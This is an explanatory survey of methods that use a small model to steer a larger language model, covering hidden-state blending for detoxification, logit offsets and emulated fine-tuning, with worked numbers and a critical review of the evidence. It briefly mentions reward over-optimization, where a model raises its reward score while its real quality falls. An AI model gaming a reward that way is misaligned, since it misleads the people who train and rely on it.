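# Using a small auxiliary model to correct or steer a larger language model: evidence from calibration and weak-to-strong transfer

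## How a large language model produces text, and where a small model can act on it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything written so far. Developers change its behaviour mostly by training it further, which is slow and expensive for the largest models. Researchers have therefore tried training a much smaller model (the small or auxiliary model) and using it to correct or steer the large one (the large or target model). The small model usually has less knowledge and weaker reasoning than the large one, which raises the question of when to trust its corrections.

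Using a small model to adjust a large one could save some of the computation needed to train the large model further. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports how much computation went into Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). One stage of its later training compared four settings, each run on 256 processors for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 processor-hours. The team then produced the improved version 3.1 by running reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. These figures cover only the final runs, and Lambert says that working out the recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the last few runs. By contrast, Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer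 Fusion with a Calibration Model*, set out to make 32-layer models less toxic with a 3-layer model, which they trained once and then attached to four different large models.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. In their textbook chapter *Transformers*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) divide the network into three parts: an input encoding, a stack of layers and an output stage.

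A tokenizer first cuts a text such as "So long and thanks for" into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common way to build the vocabulary is to repeatedly merge the symbols that most often occur side by side in a large collection of text. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare words as several. Two models with different tokenizers may cut the same sentence in different places, which makes it harder for one to correct the other token by token.

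Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers stored as a row in the embedding matrix; *d* is 4,096 in the models that Tian and colleagues used. The model adds information about the token's position and passes the vector through a stack of layers, which may number from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has two main components. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a feedforward network then transforms the result at each position separately. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", attention puts high weight on both "chicken" and "road" when computing the vector for "it", because "it" could still refer to either.

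The vector at a token position after a given layer is the hidden state. A layer adds its contribution to the hidden state and does not overwrite it, as the notation of Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, makes plain:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_1$ is the initial embedding and $F_l$ is the contribution of layer $l$. If an outside program adds a vector at some layer, every later layer receives that vector as part of its input.

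After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix. The product is a list of raw scores, the logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, lower values concentrate probability on the leading tokens, and higher values even it out. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, work through a toy case in which only four tokens can follow "So long and thanks for":

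| Token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The software running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the pass. If it draws "all", the next pass gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This continues until the model produces an end marker. Always taking the most probable token instead, called greedy decoding, tends to give generic, repetitive text.

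Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so "all" is the most likely token in every column. Changing a single logit can change the order. At $\tau = 1$, subtracting 1 from the logit of "all" lowers its probability from 0.44 to 0.23 and raises that of "the" from 0.33 to 0.46, which makes "the" the most likely token. In general, adding $c$ to one logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by $e^c$ (at $\tau = 1$). A modest correction can therefore change which token is most likely when the top probabilities are close, but it has little effect when one token is far ahead.

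### Where a small model can act

This path, together with the training that comes before it, offers six points of action.

- At the final hidden state, a method can blend the small model's own last vector into the large model's, as Tian and colleagues do.
- In a middle layer, it can add a steering vector, a direction associated with some behaviour, which Bello and colleagues derived from a small model and carried over to a larger one.
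- At the logits, it can raise or lower the large model's score for each token according to the small model's scores.
- Once the text is finished, the small model can rewrite it.
- Alongside an answer, the small model can estimate how likely the answer is to be right and leave the wording alone.
- During training, the small model can supply the signal from which the large model learns, as in weak-to-strong training, where a less capable model labels the data.

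Only the training signal changes the large model's weights. The other interventions act while the model runs or after it has finished, so an operator can switch them off, but they require the small model to run as well, often at every token.

The methods also differ in what the two models must have in common. Rewriting finished text requires only a shared language, and it works even when the large model is available only through a company's website. Correcting logits requires access to those scores and either matching vocabularies or a way to match them. Mixing hidden states is the most demanding, because the numbers in one model's vectors have no fixed meaning in the other's, so the method needs a way to translate between them. The effect of changing a hidden state also depends on the layer. A change to the final hidden state passes only through the output stage, so it affects the next token's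 scores almost directly. A change in a middle layer must first pass through all the remaining layers, which may strengthen it or cancel it out.

### Training a model further, and measuring the change

Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, using new data to adjust some or all of its weights. It is the standard alternative to everything listed above, and researchers usually make the small model this way too.

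To tell how far a correction has moved a model, they often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability where $Q$ puts little. In the four-token example, if $Q$ is the original distribution at $\tau = 1$ and $P$ is the distribution after lowering the logit of "all" by 1, the divergence is about 0.10 (with natural logarithms). Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.11. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one.

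Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = P(w_1, \dots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

so a model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. In the example above, "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, which makes a perplexity of about 1.7 for those two tokens. Lower is better. Researchers who alter a model's output use perplexity to check that the text is still fluent, but it is a limited check, since a well-worded falsehood can score very well. Jurafsky and Martin add that the measure depends on how many tokens a text contains, so it is hard to compare two models that have very different tokenizers.

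Reinforcement learning is the other main way to train a model further. The model writes answers, a scoring function gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. In the version that developed from human preferences, the scoring function is itself a trained model. It is only a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert considers over-optimization, where a model earns a higher score while its real quality falls, unavoidable with such a reward. In bad cases the model repeats itself, switches languages or sets out tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

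$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference. The weight $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\star}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

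with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With $\beta = 1$, B rises to about 0.40. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to about 0.65. Taking logarithms, ideal training adds $r/\beta$ to the log-probability of each answer, less a constant for the prompt. The effect of training is then something one can write down apart from the model that underwent it, and that makes it at least conceivable to learn the change on a small model and apply it to a large one.

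Whether that works may depend on how closely the two models are related. A model family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, generally with the same tokenizer, similar architecture and similar training data. Examples include Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion. Bello and colleagues expect such models to have related internal representations because they share a tokenizer and data. The four large models in the work of Tian and colleagues are even more closely related, since all of them build on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Results from such a set are therefore weak evidence of how a corrector would perform on an unrelated model.

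### Two meanings of "calibration"

Tian and colleagues use "calibration" to mean correcting what a model writes. Their calibration model is a small network trained on safe text and meant to change the words the large model produces.

In statistics the word has an older meaning, which concerns the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, define confidence calibration by the condition

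$$\Pr(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = \beta) = \beta$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's most probable answer, $\hat{P}$ the probability it gives that answer and $Y$ the correct one. ($\beta$ here is simply a confidence level and has nothing to do with the penalty weight above.) Of all the answers that a model gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is the usual measure of failure.

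A model can do well on one count and badly on the other. For example, a model that produces insults may still have accurate confidence in its answers to factual questions. The remedies also differ. Suppose the four tokens in the table were answers to a question, and answers of this kind were right only 27% of the time. At $\tau = 1$ the leading answer has a probability of 0.44, which is too high. Setting $\tau = 10$ lowers it to 0.27, which corrects the overconfidence without changing the leading answer, "all". Shen and colleagues chose to adjust temperature partly because doing so leaves the large model's answers, and so its accuracy, unchanged under greedy decoding. They also point to separate work in which "calibration" means removing the bias that comes from the choice and order of examples in a prompt.

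### Known faults and tasks the supervisor cannot judge

People can define toxicity in advance, collect text without it, and test for it afterwards. Tian and colleagues trained their small model on a safety dataset of about 262,000 examples and tested the result on 1,199 prompts known to draw toxic text out of language models. Two of the large models were specialised in medicine and finance. The small model did not need to match them in either subject, because it only had to learn what safe text looks like. It could still make the output worse in areas it had never learned, because the blending affects every token, harmful or not. Anyone can check for this by comparing the output with and without the correction.

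To estimate confidence, the small model of Shen and colleagues takes the large model's internal features for the questions in a dataset and outputs a single number, the temperature to use. It was trained on other tasks with known correct answers. Because a small model of this sort doesn't answer the questions itself, it can be useful on questions far beyond its own ability, provided that the new task resembles the ones it was trained on.

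Neither case covers a supervisor that has to judge work it cannot do. Suppose a small model labels the answers to hard problems, and some of its labels are wrong, but nobody involved can tell which. A large model trained on those labels may learn the mistakes too, or it may rely on what it learned earlier and become more accurate than its supervisor. Success in removing insults is weak evidence about which will happen, because in that case the designers already knew what a good result looked like.

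## Blending a small model's final hidden state into the large model's

In the detoxification method that Tian and colleagues proposed in June 2025, a small calibration model reads the same prompt as the large model. Before the large model chooses each token, the software mixes a little of the small model's final hidden state into the large model's. The method does not change the large model's weights or prompts.

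### Training the small model

Tian and colleagues gave the three-layer calibration model the token embeddings of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, Meta's conversational version of Llama 2. The small model therefore started with some knowledge of how words relate and could mostly learn to avoid toxicity during training. They trained it by ordinary next-token prediction on the safety dataset, WildJailbreak. The loss has no separate penalty for toxic words. They expect training on non-toxic outputs to make such words less likely without one.

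They give no parameter count for the small model, but it can be roughly estimated. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens*, count 6.74 billion parameters in Llama-7b, which has the same shape as the four large models here. The input embeddings and the output matrix each hold 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 0.26 billion together, which leaves roughly 0.2 billion for each of the 32 layers. If the small model's three layers have the same inner dimensions, and its embeddings and output matrix are the same size, it has about 0.87 billion parameters, or 13% of the large model's total. Running its three layers beside the large model's 32 would add about 9% to the layer computation for each token.

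That adds little overhead for this kind of method. Yuan and colleagues use "calibration model" more broadly, for any extra model whose signals adjust another model's choice of tokens, and they note that such models are often large. In one method they measured, a second Llama-7b scored candidate tokens for the first, which raised running time to 2.07 times the original and memory to 2.02 times. They instead inserted extra parameters into the large model so that it produces the scores alongside its normal output, which raised running time to only 1.03 times the original and memory to 1.26 times.

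### Fitting the alignment matrix

Tian and colleagues fit a matrix $A$ to translate the small model's vectors into the large model's space. With 4,096 dimensions on each side, $A$ has about 16.8 million entries. The small model needs training only once, but $A$ has to be refitted for each large model because it depends on that model's embeddings.

The fitting works like a multiple-choice quiz. The software takes a token that appears in both vocabularies, looks up its embedding $e$ in the small model and computes $z = Ae$. It then compares $z$ with the large model's embedding of the same token, $e^{*}$, and with the large model's embeddings of ten other tokens drawn at random, $e^-_1, \dots, e^-_{10}$. The loss is

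$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot e^{*})}{\exp(z \cdot e^{*}) + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \exp(z \cdot e^-_k)}$$

If $z$ matches all eleven candidates equally well, the loss is $\log 11$, or about 2.40. If its product with the right token exceeds each of the others by 5, the loss drops to about 0.07. This use of wrong answers, called negative sampling, prevents training from mapping every token to the same point.

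### The blend, and what it does to the scores

While the large model is running, both models process the text so far, and the software computes

$$h = \alpha\, A\, h_{\text{small}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{large}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. The result replaces the large model's final hidden state, and the output stage turns it into a choice of token as usual.

Because the output stage multiplies by a matrix $W$, the blend has a simple equivalent:

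$$W h = \alpha\, (W A\, h_{\text{small}}) + (1-\alpha)\, (W h_{\text{large}})$$

The term $W h_{\text{large}}$ is the large model's ordinary list of logits, and $W A h_{\text{small}}$ is the list that the large model's output matrix would produce from the small model's translated vector. Blending the hidden states is therefore the same as taking a weighted sum of the two lists. After the softmax (at temperature 1), each token's probability is proportional to $p_{\text{small}}^{0.1} \times p_{\text{large}}^{0.9}$. The method is closely related to those that add a small model's score offsets directly to the large model's logits, but here both lists come from the large model's output matrix, so they automatically cover the same vocabulary.

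The formula also limits the small model's influence. For any two tokens, the new gap in logits is 0.9 times the large model's gap plus 0.1 times the small model's. The small model can therefore reverse the large model's ranking of two tokens only if its own gap is in the opposite direction and more than nine times as large.

Take hidden states with two dimensions and a vocabulary of two tokens, "idiot" and "neighbour", whose rows in $W$ are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the large model's final hidden state is (1, 0.8). Its logits are 2.0 and 1.8, so "idiot" has a probability of 0.55. The small model's vector is (1.5, 0.5), and $A$ turns it by 90 degrees into (−0.5, 1.5), with logits of −1.0 and 1.0. The blend is

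$$0.1 \times (-0.5,\ 1.5) + 0.9 \times (1,\ 0.8) = (0.85,\ 0.87)$$

which gives logits of 1.70 and 1.72. Mixing the two lists of scores gives the same numbers, since 0.1 × (−1.0) + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.70 and 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.72. The probability of "idiot" falls just below one half, and greedy decoding now picks "neighbour".

If $A$ is skipped and (1.5, 0.5) is blended in directly, the logits become 2.10 and 1.82, and the probability of "idiot" rises to 0.57. An untranslated vector can therefore make the output worse, however good the small model is. If the large model starts with logits of 5.0 and 1.0, the correct blend lowers the probability of "idiot" only from 0.98 to 0.97.

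The equality holds exactly when nothing but a matrix multiplication follows the blend. Llama models have one more operation at this point. They first rescale the last hidden state by its root mean square, in the form that Yuan and colleagues write as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(h^2) + \epsilon}} \cdot \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a vector of learned weights and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. If the software normalises both models' vectors first and then blends them, the weighted sum remains exact. If it blends first, the normalisation divides by the size of the blend, and the logits become

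$$\frac{\alpha\, r_{\text{small}}\, u_{\text{small}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{large}}\, u_{\text{large}}}{r_{\text{blend}}}$$

Here $r$ is the root mean square of each vector, and $u$ is the logits the vector would give by itself after normalisation. The weights are no longer fixed at 0.1 and 0.9, because a vector with a larger $r$ counts for more. The overall scale also changes from one token to the next, much like changing the temperature at each token.

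In the toy example (with $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$), "idiot" stays in the lead at 0.505 if normalisation comes first, but drops to 0.494 and loses the lead if blending comes first. Tian and colleagues describe the blend as replacing the final-layer hidden state before decoding, but do not specify whether this happens before or after normalisation.

### Results on four Llama 2 models

Tian and colleagues ran three versions of each of the four large models on the 1,199 test prompts: unchanged, with the small model's raw vector blended in, and with that vector translated by $A$ and blended in. Lower is better for both toxicity and perplexity.

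| Large model | Toxicity: original | without A | with A | Perplexity: original | without A | with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama2_7b_chat_uncensored | 41.59 | 42.48 | 41.07 | 4.62 | 5.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-2-7b-GTL-Delta | 39.15 | 40.43 | 38.56 | 5.64 | 6.20 | 6.18 |
| meditron-7b (medicine) | 46.18 | 47.09 | 46.17 | 5.20 | 5.71 | 5.16 |
| Llama2-7b-Finance | 41.87 | 41.11 | 38.59 | 7.05 | 7.61 | 7.39 |

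With the full method, toxicity falls by 0.52, 0.59, 0.01 and 3.28 points in the four models. The average is 1.1 points, with the finance model accounting for three quarters of the total reduction. Without $A$, toxicity rises in three of the four models and perplexity rises in all of them. Translating the vector consistently gives lower toxicity than not translating it, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The gain over leaving the large model alone is smaller in every model except the finance one.

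Tian and colleagues report one figure per cell, without error bars. They say they follow the evaluation in Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024). That paper, *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, scored generated text with the automatic toxicity classifier Detoxify and reported the mean and standard deviation over three runs. On GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model, the standard deviations were 0.58 points for a fine-tuning method and 0.89 for the paper's own method. Differences of about half a point are no larger than these standard deviations. The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty. For scores between 0 and 100 with a mean near 41, the standard error over 1,199 prompts can be as much as 1.4 points. Comparing two settings on the same prompts usually reduces this error, but calculating the reduction would require the score for each prompt.

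Tian and colleagues also compare their method with no rival. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, tested several on the same kind of prompts, again with Detoxify. They worked with newer models, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the starting levels are similar. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average score (rescaled here to run from 0 to 100) fell from 42.7 to

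- 36.8 after fine-tuning on safe examples,
- 35.9 with a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly,
- 27.5 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts,
- 24.5 with their own method, which finds directions associated with toxicity and removes them from the weights.

The smallest improvement from any of their seven methods on any of the four models in their main comparison was 2.9 points. Among Tian and colleagues' results, only the one for finance was larger.

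Another check by Duan and colleagues helps in judging small changes. They removed randomly chosen directions from the weights, an edit unrelated to toxicity. The score rose by 1.0 and 0.4 points on two models and fell by 1.4 and 1.0 on the other two. Three of the four drops that Tian and colleagues found are within that range.

### What the small model contributed

Even for the finance model, it is hard to tell whether safety training caused the improvement. Tian and colleagues did not run the obvious control, a three-layer model with the same embeddings and no training on safe text. If blending in that model's vector lowered toxicity just as much, the effect would have to come from disturbing the large model in some general way. The only component they tested removing was $A$, and they report results for only one value of $\alpha$.

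$A$ may also work partly by shrinking a harmful input. If the translated vector were close to zero, the large model would behave almost as it did before. Under greedy decoding its output would not change, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. The medical model's results fit this explanation well, with toxicity of 46.17 against 46.18 and perplexity of 5.16 against 5.20. The finance model's results do not, and neither do those of LLaMA-2-7b-GTL-Delta, where perplexity rose by 0.54. Measuring the length of the translated vectors would show whether the explanation is right. The alignment loss does not determine that length. Once every token matches its counterpart best, doubling $A$ lowers the loss further, so the scale of $A$ depends on when training stops. Changing that scale has the same effect on the blend as changing $\alpha$.

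$A$ is also fitted using token embeddings, but the blend applies it to final hidden states. An embedding represents the token the model has just read, while a final hidden state is used to predict the next one. Llama 2 uses separate weights for its input embeddings and output matrix, so aligning the two models' embeddings does not guarantee that their final hidden states align.

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, show that two models' hidden states can have little in common even when their dimensions match. They compared RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent network, with Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer. Both have 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions, the same tokenizer and base models trained on the same collection of text. On a standard similarity index that runs from 0 to 1, hidden states at the same depth averaged only 0.05. The best affine map they fitted to pairs of hidden states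 from the same token positions predicted about half the variation in the other model's states. When they trained a nonlinear converter and then shuffled the pairs at random, its predictions became worse than guessing the average, so what it had learned depended on matching the right positions.

Tian and colleagues' case is easier in some respects because all their models share Llama 2 ancestry. But they describe only the small model's embeddings as inherited, so its three layers may well have learned different coordinates from the large model's. Fitting $A$ on pairs of final hidden states would address that directly.

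The paper's two sample outputs raise a different doubt, because the corrected model writes "up the upcoming re-election" in both. One prompt is a political sentence about Clint Eastwood that breaks off after "he's screwing", and the other is a fragment of abuse ending in "Hey, man". The original model continues both with an insult. The corrected model's phrase fits the first prompt grammatically but makes no sense after the second. The repetition could be a copying error, or the blend could be driving unrelated prompts towards one stock phrase. Tian and colleagues do not comment on it, and they describe the new text as neutral content that maintains context, which is hard to accept for the second prompt.

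The paper describes the toxicity reductions as moderate but argues that the scores understate the benefit, because the text changes considerably and loses essential toxic content. Two examples with the same continuation are not enough evidence to favor that interpretation over the scores. The paper calls the work a small step and expects better tuning of the small model and of the alignment to help. The experiments cover one size of large model and one architecture, and there appears to be no published follow-up on larger or unrelated models. They show that the method takes little compute and can be attached to several closely related models. They do not show that it reliably reduces toxicity, though the finance model provides the best evidence that it might.

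### Learning the connection along with the task

Tian and colleagues train the small model by itself and connect it afterwards. An older design trains it in the large model's company. Zeldes, Padnos and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Report*, introduced auxiliary tuning at the company AI21 Labs, adding the two models' logits before the softmax:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; a) = \text{softmax}\left(u_{\text{large}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + u_{\text{aux}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}; a)\right)$$

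Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $a$ is a property the output should have, such as a topic or a required word. Training adjusts only the auxiliary model, to raise the probability that the sum gives to the desired text. Where the large model already predicts the right token, the auxiliary model has little to learn. The calibration model, by contrast, learns to predict safe text in full, and the blend pulls the large model towards those predictions even where the large model was already right.

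Zeldes and colleagues justify the sum with Bayes' rule, by which $P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; a)$ is proportional to $P(a \mid x_t; x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. The large model supplies the second factor, which makes the text fluent. The auxiliary model needs to learn only the first, the probability that the next token leads to text with property $a$. This task is closer to classifying text than to writing it, so a small model may be enough.

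They also describe a variant that is an early form of blending final hidden states. The auxiliary model reads features from the large model's lower layers, and a trained affine map $P$ maps its final hidden state into the large model's space. The large model's embedding table $W$ then converts the result into logits. Since $W h_{\text{large}} + W P(h_{\text{aux}}) = W(h_{\text{large}} + P(h_{\text{aux}}))$, adding the two sets of logits is the same as adding the mapped hidden state to the large model's. $P$ is trained on the task itself, with the vectors it will have to map in use, so it avoids the mismatch in $A$.

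In their published experiment, Zeldes and colleagues required the model to use a given word, such as continuing "My salary is really low" with a sentence containing "nevertheless". They compared it with a transformer trained from scratch with the keyword placed before the text. Both included the keyword about equally often, but the auxiliary version produced fluent sentences after much less training. This shows that a frozen large model's fluency can carry over to a new task. It is little evidence about whether the method can remove faults, and they did not report how it compares with fine-tuning the large model.

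Later designs moved the connection into the middle layers. In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) keep both models' weights fixed and train a projection and an attention step between them. The large model's hidden state is the query that selects useful information from the small model's states, and the result is added to the large model's own vector. The amount the small model contributes can therefore vary from token to token.

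### Two frozen models running in parallel

Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, published in May 2026, let information flow both ways at every token. A primary model writes the answer while an auxiliary model runs beside it and operates a tool, such as a calculator. The two exchange hidden states at chosen layers. The receiving model's state becomes

$$h_{\text{new}} = (1-\sigma)\, h_{\text{receiver}} + \sigma\, f(h_{\text{sender}}), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sigmoid}\left(g(h_{\text{receiver}})\right)$$

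This has the same form as Tian and colleagues' blend, except that a trained network $f$ replaces the matrix $A$, and a trained gate $\sigma$, which depends on the receiver's current state, replaces the constant $\alpha$. As $\sigma$ increases from 0 to 1, the output of $f$ replaces more of the receiver's own state. Flamant and colleagues train only these connecting networks, about 1% of the combined parameters, on the ordinary next-token losses of both models. The training examples have to place each tool call at a point where the auxiliary model already has enough information to determine what to compute.

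The arithmetic experiment used two coupled copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, and only the auxiliary copy had a calculator. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and GSM8K-IRL is a harder rewording with workplace settings and decimal numbers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Set-up | Trained parameters | Arithmetic | GSM8K | GSM8K-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
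| Primary model alone | none | 36.2 | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| Connection trained, auxiliary model bypassed | 16 million | 48.0 | 40.9 | 9.2 |
| Coupled through a translation network | 16 million | 96.5 | 39.1 | 17.1 |
| Coupled without translation, with small adapters | 0.9 million | 84.2 | 40.8 | 22.2 |

The row with the bypassed auxiliary model is the kind of control missing from the detoxification work. Flamant and colleagues trained the same 16 million parameters on the same data, but sent the primary model's signal through the connection and straight back. Arithmetic improved by 12 points, compared with 60 when the auxiliary model and its calculator were included, so most of the gain came from those two components. The 96.5% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from 890 choices of layers, though 95% of those choices beat the primary model alone.

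The gate learned when to open without anyone specifying a pattern. In one worked problem, the signal from the auxiliary to the primary model stayed near zero until the calculator returned 2300.87, then jumped. In a separate run on multiplication, accuracy stayed at zero for the first 28,000 training examples, then reached 40 to 60% within another 4,000 to 8,000. Answers could not improve until the connection carried the right numbers to the calculator.

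Even between identical models, passing hidden states across unchanged and training only a simple gate gave just 39.0% accuracy on arithmetic. Adding small trainable adapters to the models' layers raised this to an average of 68.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over five runs. On the harder word problems, though, the best set-up with adapters and no translation outperformed the learned translation network. Flamant and colleagues suggest that the translation network fits its training examples closely and transfers less well to new ones.

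On the ZebraLogic benchmark of logic puzzles, two copies of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a constraint solver scored 64.7%, compared with 37.5% for one copy reasoning step by step and 7.5% for the bypassed version. The result depended heavily on the training puzzles. A shorter training run scored 48.3%, but the same run scored only 10.3% when its training puzzles had no clues phrased in ZebraLogic's style, even though it scored 81.1% on new puzzles like those it was trained on.

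Coupling also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, where none of the 890 configurations matched the 49.6% that the primary model scored alone. Most of the loss occurred even when the auxiliary model was bypassed. Flamant and colleagues think that altering the hidden states disrupts reasoning the model already does well, while the calculator adds little because the arithmetic is simple. On the MATH benchmark, a pair of 4-billion-parameter models with access to Python scored 62.5%, while one of them thinking at length alone scored 81.6%. The pair still solved 127 problems that the single model missed.

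The auxiliary model in these experiments was as large as the primary one, and running both can double the computation. Its advantage came from a tool that gave reliable answers. A three-layer model trained on safe text has no such source, and a learned gate could at best suppress its contribution where it doesn't help.

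## Adding a small model's preferences to the large model's next-token scores

Blending final hidden states averages the small model's next-token predictions with the large model's, including the parts that come from the small model's weak knowledge. Another method adds only what fine-tuning changed in the small model. At each token, it subtracts the logits of an untuned copy of the small model from those of a fine-tuned copy, then adds the difference to the logits of an untuned large model. If both copies give a token the same logit, the large model's logit for that token does not change.

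### Why a difference in scores can stand in for training

The justification starts from the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which the trained model equals the reference model times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$. Dividing both sides by the reference model and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\star}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

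The left side is the policy shift, the log-probability the model gives an answer after training minus the log-probability it gave before. It equals the reward, apart from the scale $\beta$ and a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. So anyone with both versions of the model can work out how the reward ranks answers to the same prompt without seeing the reward function.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, built a method called emulated fine-tuning on this identity. They note that it covers any fine-tuned model, even one trained without a reward. If one defines the reward as $\beta$ times the policy shift, the tuned model is the optimum for that reward by construction. Their method takes the shift from a small pair (S) and applies it to a large untuned model (L):

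$$\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{L}(y \mid x)\; \frac{\pi^{S}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{S}(y \mid x)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. For a single token, logits can replace log-probabilities, because the two differ only by a constant that the softmax removes.

If developers trained both sizes to the exact optimum with the same reward and the same $\beta$, the two policy shifts would differ only by the constant for each prompt, and the formula would reproduce the tuned large model exactly. In practice, the method assumes that the reward implied by the small model's training also suits the large model. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which uses the same arithmetic to approximate a model trained on different data, states that exact recovery requires the difference between the two large models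 to be linear in logit space.

Ordinary fine-tuning on examples can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the examples favour answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and training moves the small model's probability for A from 0.2 to 0.8. Its odds rise from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16. If the large model started at 0.6, direct training would take it to 0.8 as well, but multiplying its odds of 1.5 by 16 takes it to 0.96. The formula overshoots because it applies the small model's full change to a large model that needed a smaller one.

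The method also uses an approximation when generating text. The formula applies to whole answers, but normalising it would require an infeasible sum over all possible answers, so Mitchell and colleagues normalise at each token instead. This omits a factor for how well the text can continue after each candidate token. If the large and small untuned models were identical, that factor would always be 1 and the approximation would be exact. The more the two models differ, the more the omission can matter.

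### A worked example

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The large untuned model knows the facts but tends to give his year of birth. The small tuned model understands that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which one. With invented numbers:

| Logits | Year | Right city | Wrong city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 2 | 1 | 0 |
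| Small model, tuned | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Small model, untuned | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Offset (tuned minus untuned) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Large model plus offset | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The large model's probabilities move from about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.19, 0.51, 0.31), making the right city the most likely option. The small tuned model could not have favored the right city by itself, since it gives each city 0.45. That preference comes from the large model, though the offset lowers the odds of the right city against the wrong one from 2.7:1 to 1.6:1.

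Multiplying the offset by a strength $\alpha$ makes the correction weaker or stronger. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the year and the right city each have a probability of 0.40. At $\alpha = 2$, the year falls to 0.02, but the two cities tie at 0.49, and a larger $\alpha$ puts the wrong city ahead. Unlike blending hidden states with a small fixed weight, adding an offset has no built-in limit on the small model's influence.

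### Emulated fine-tuning

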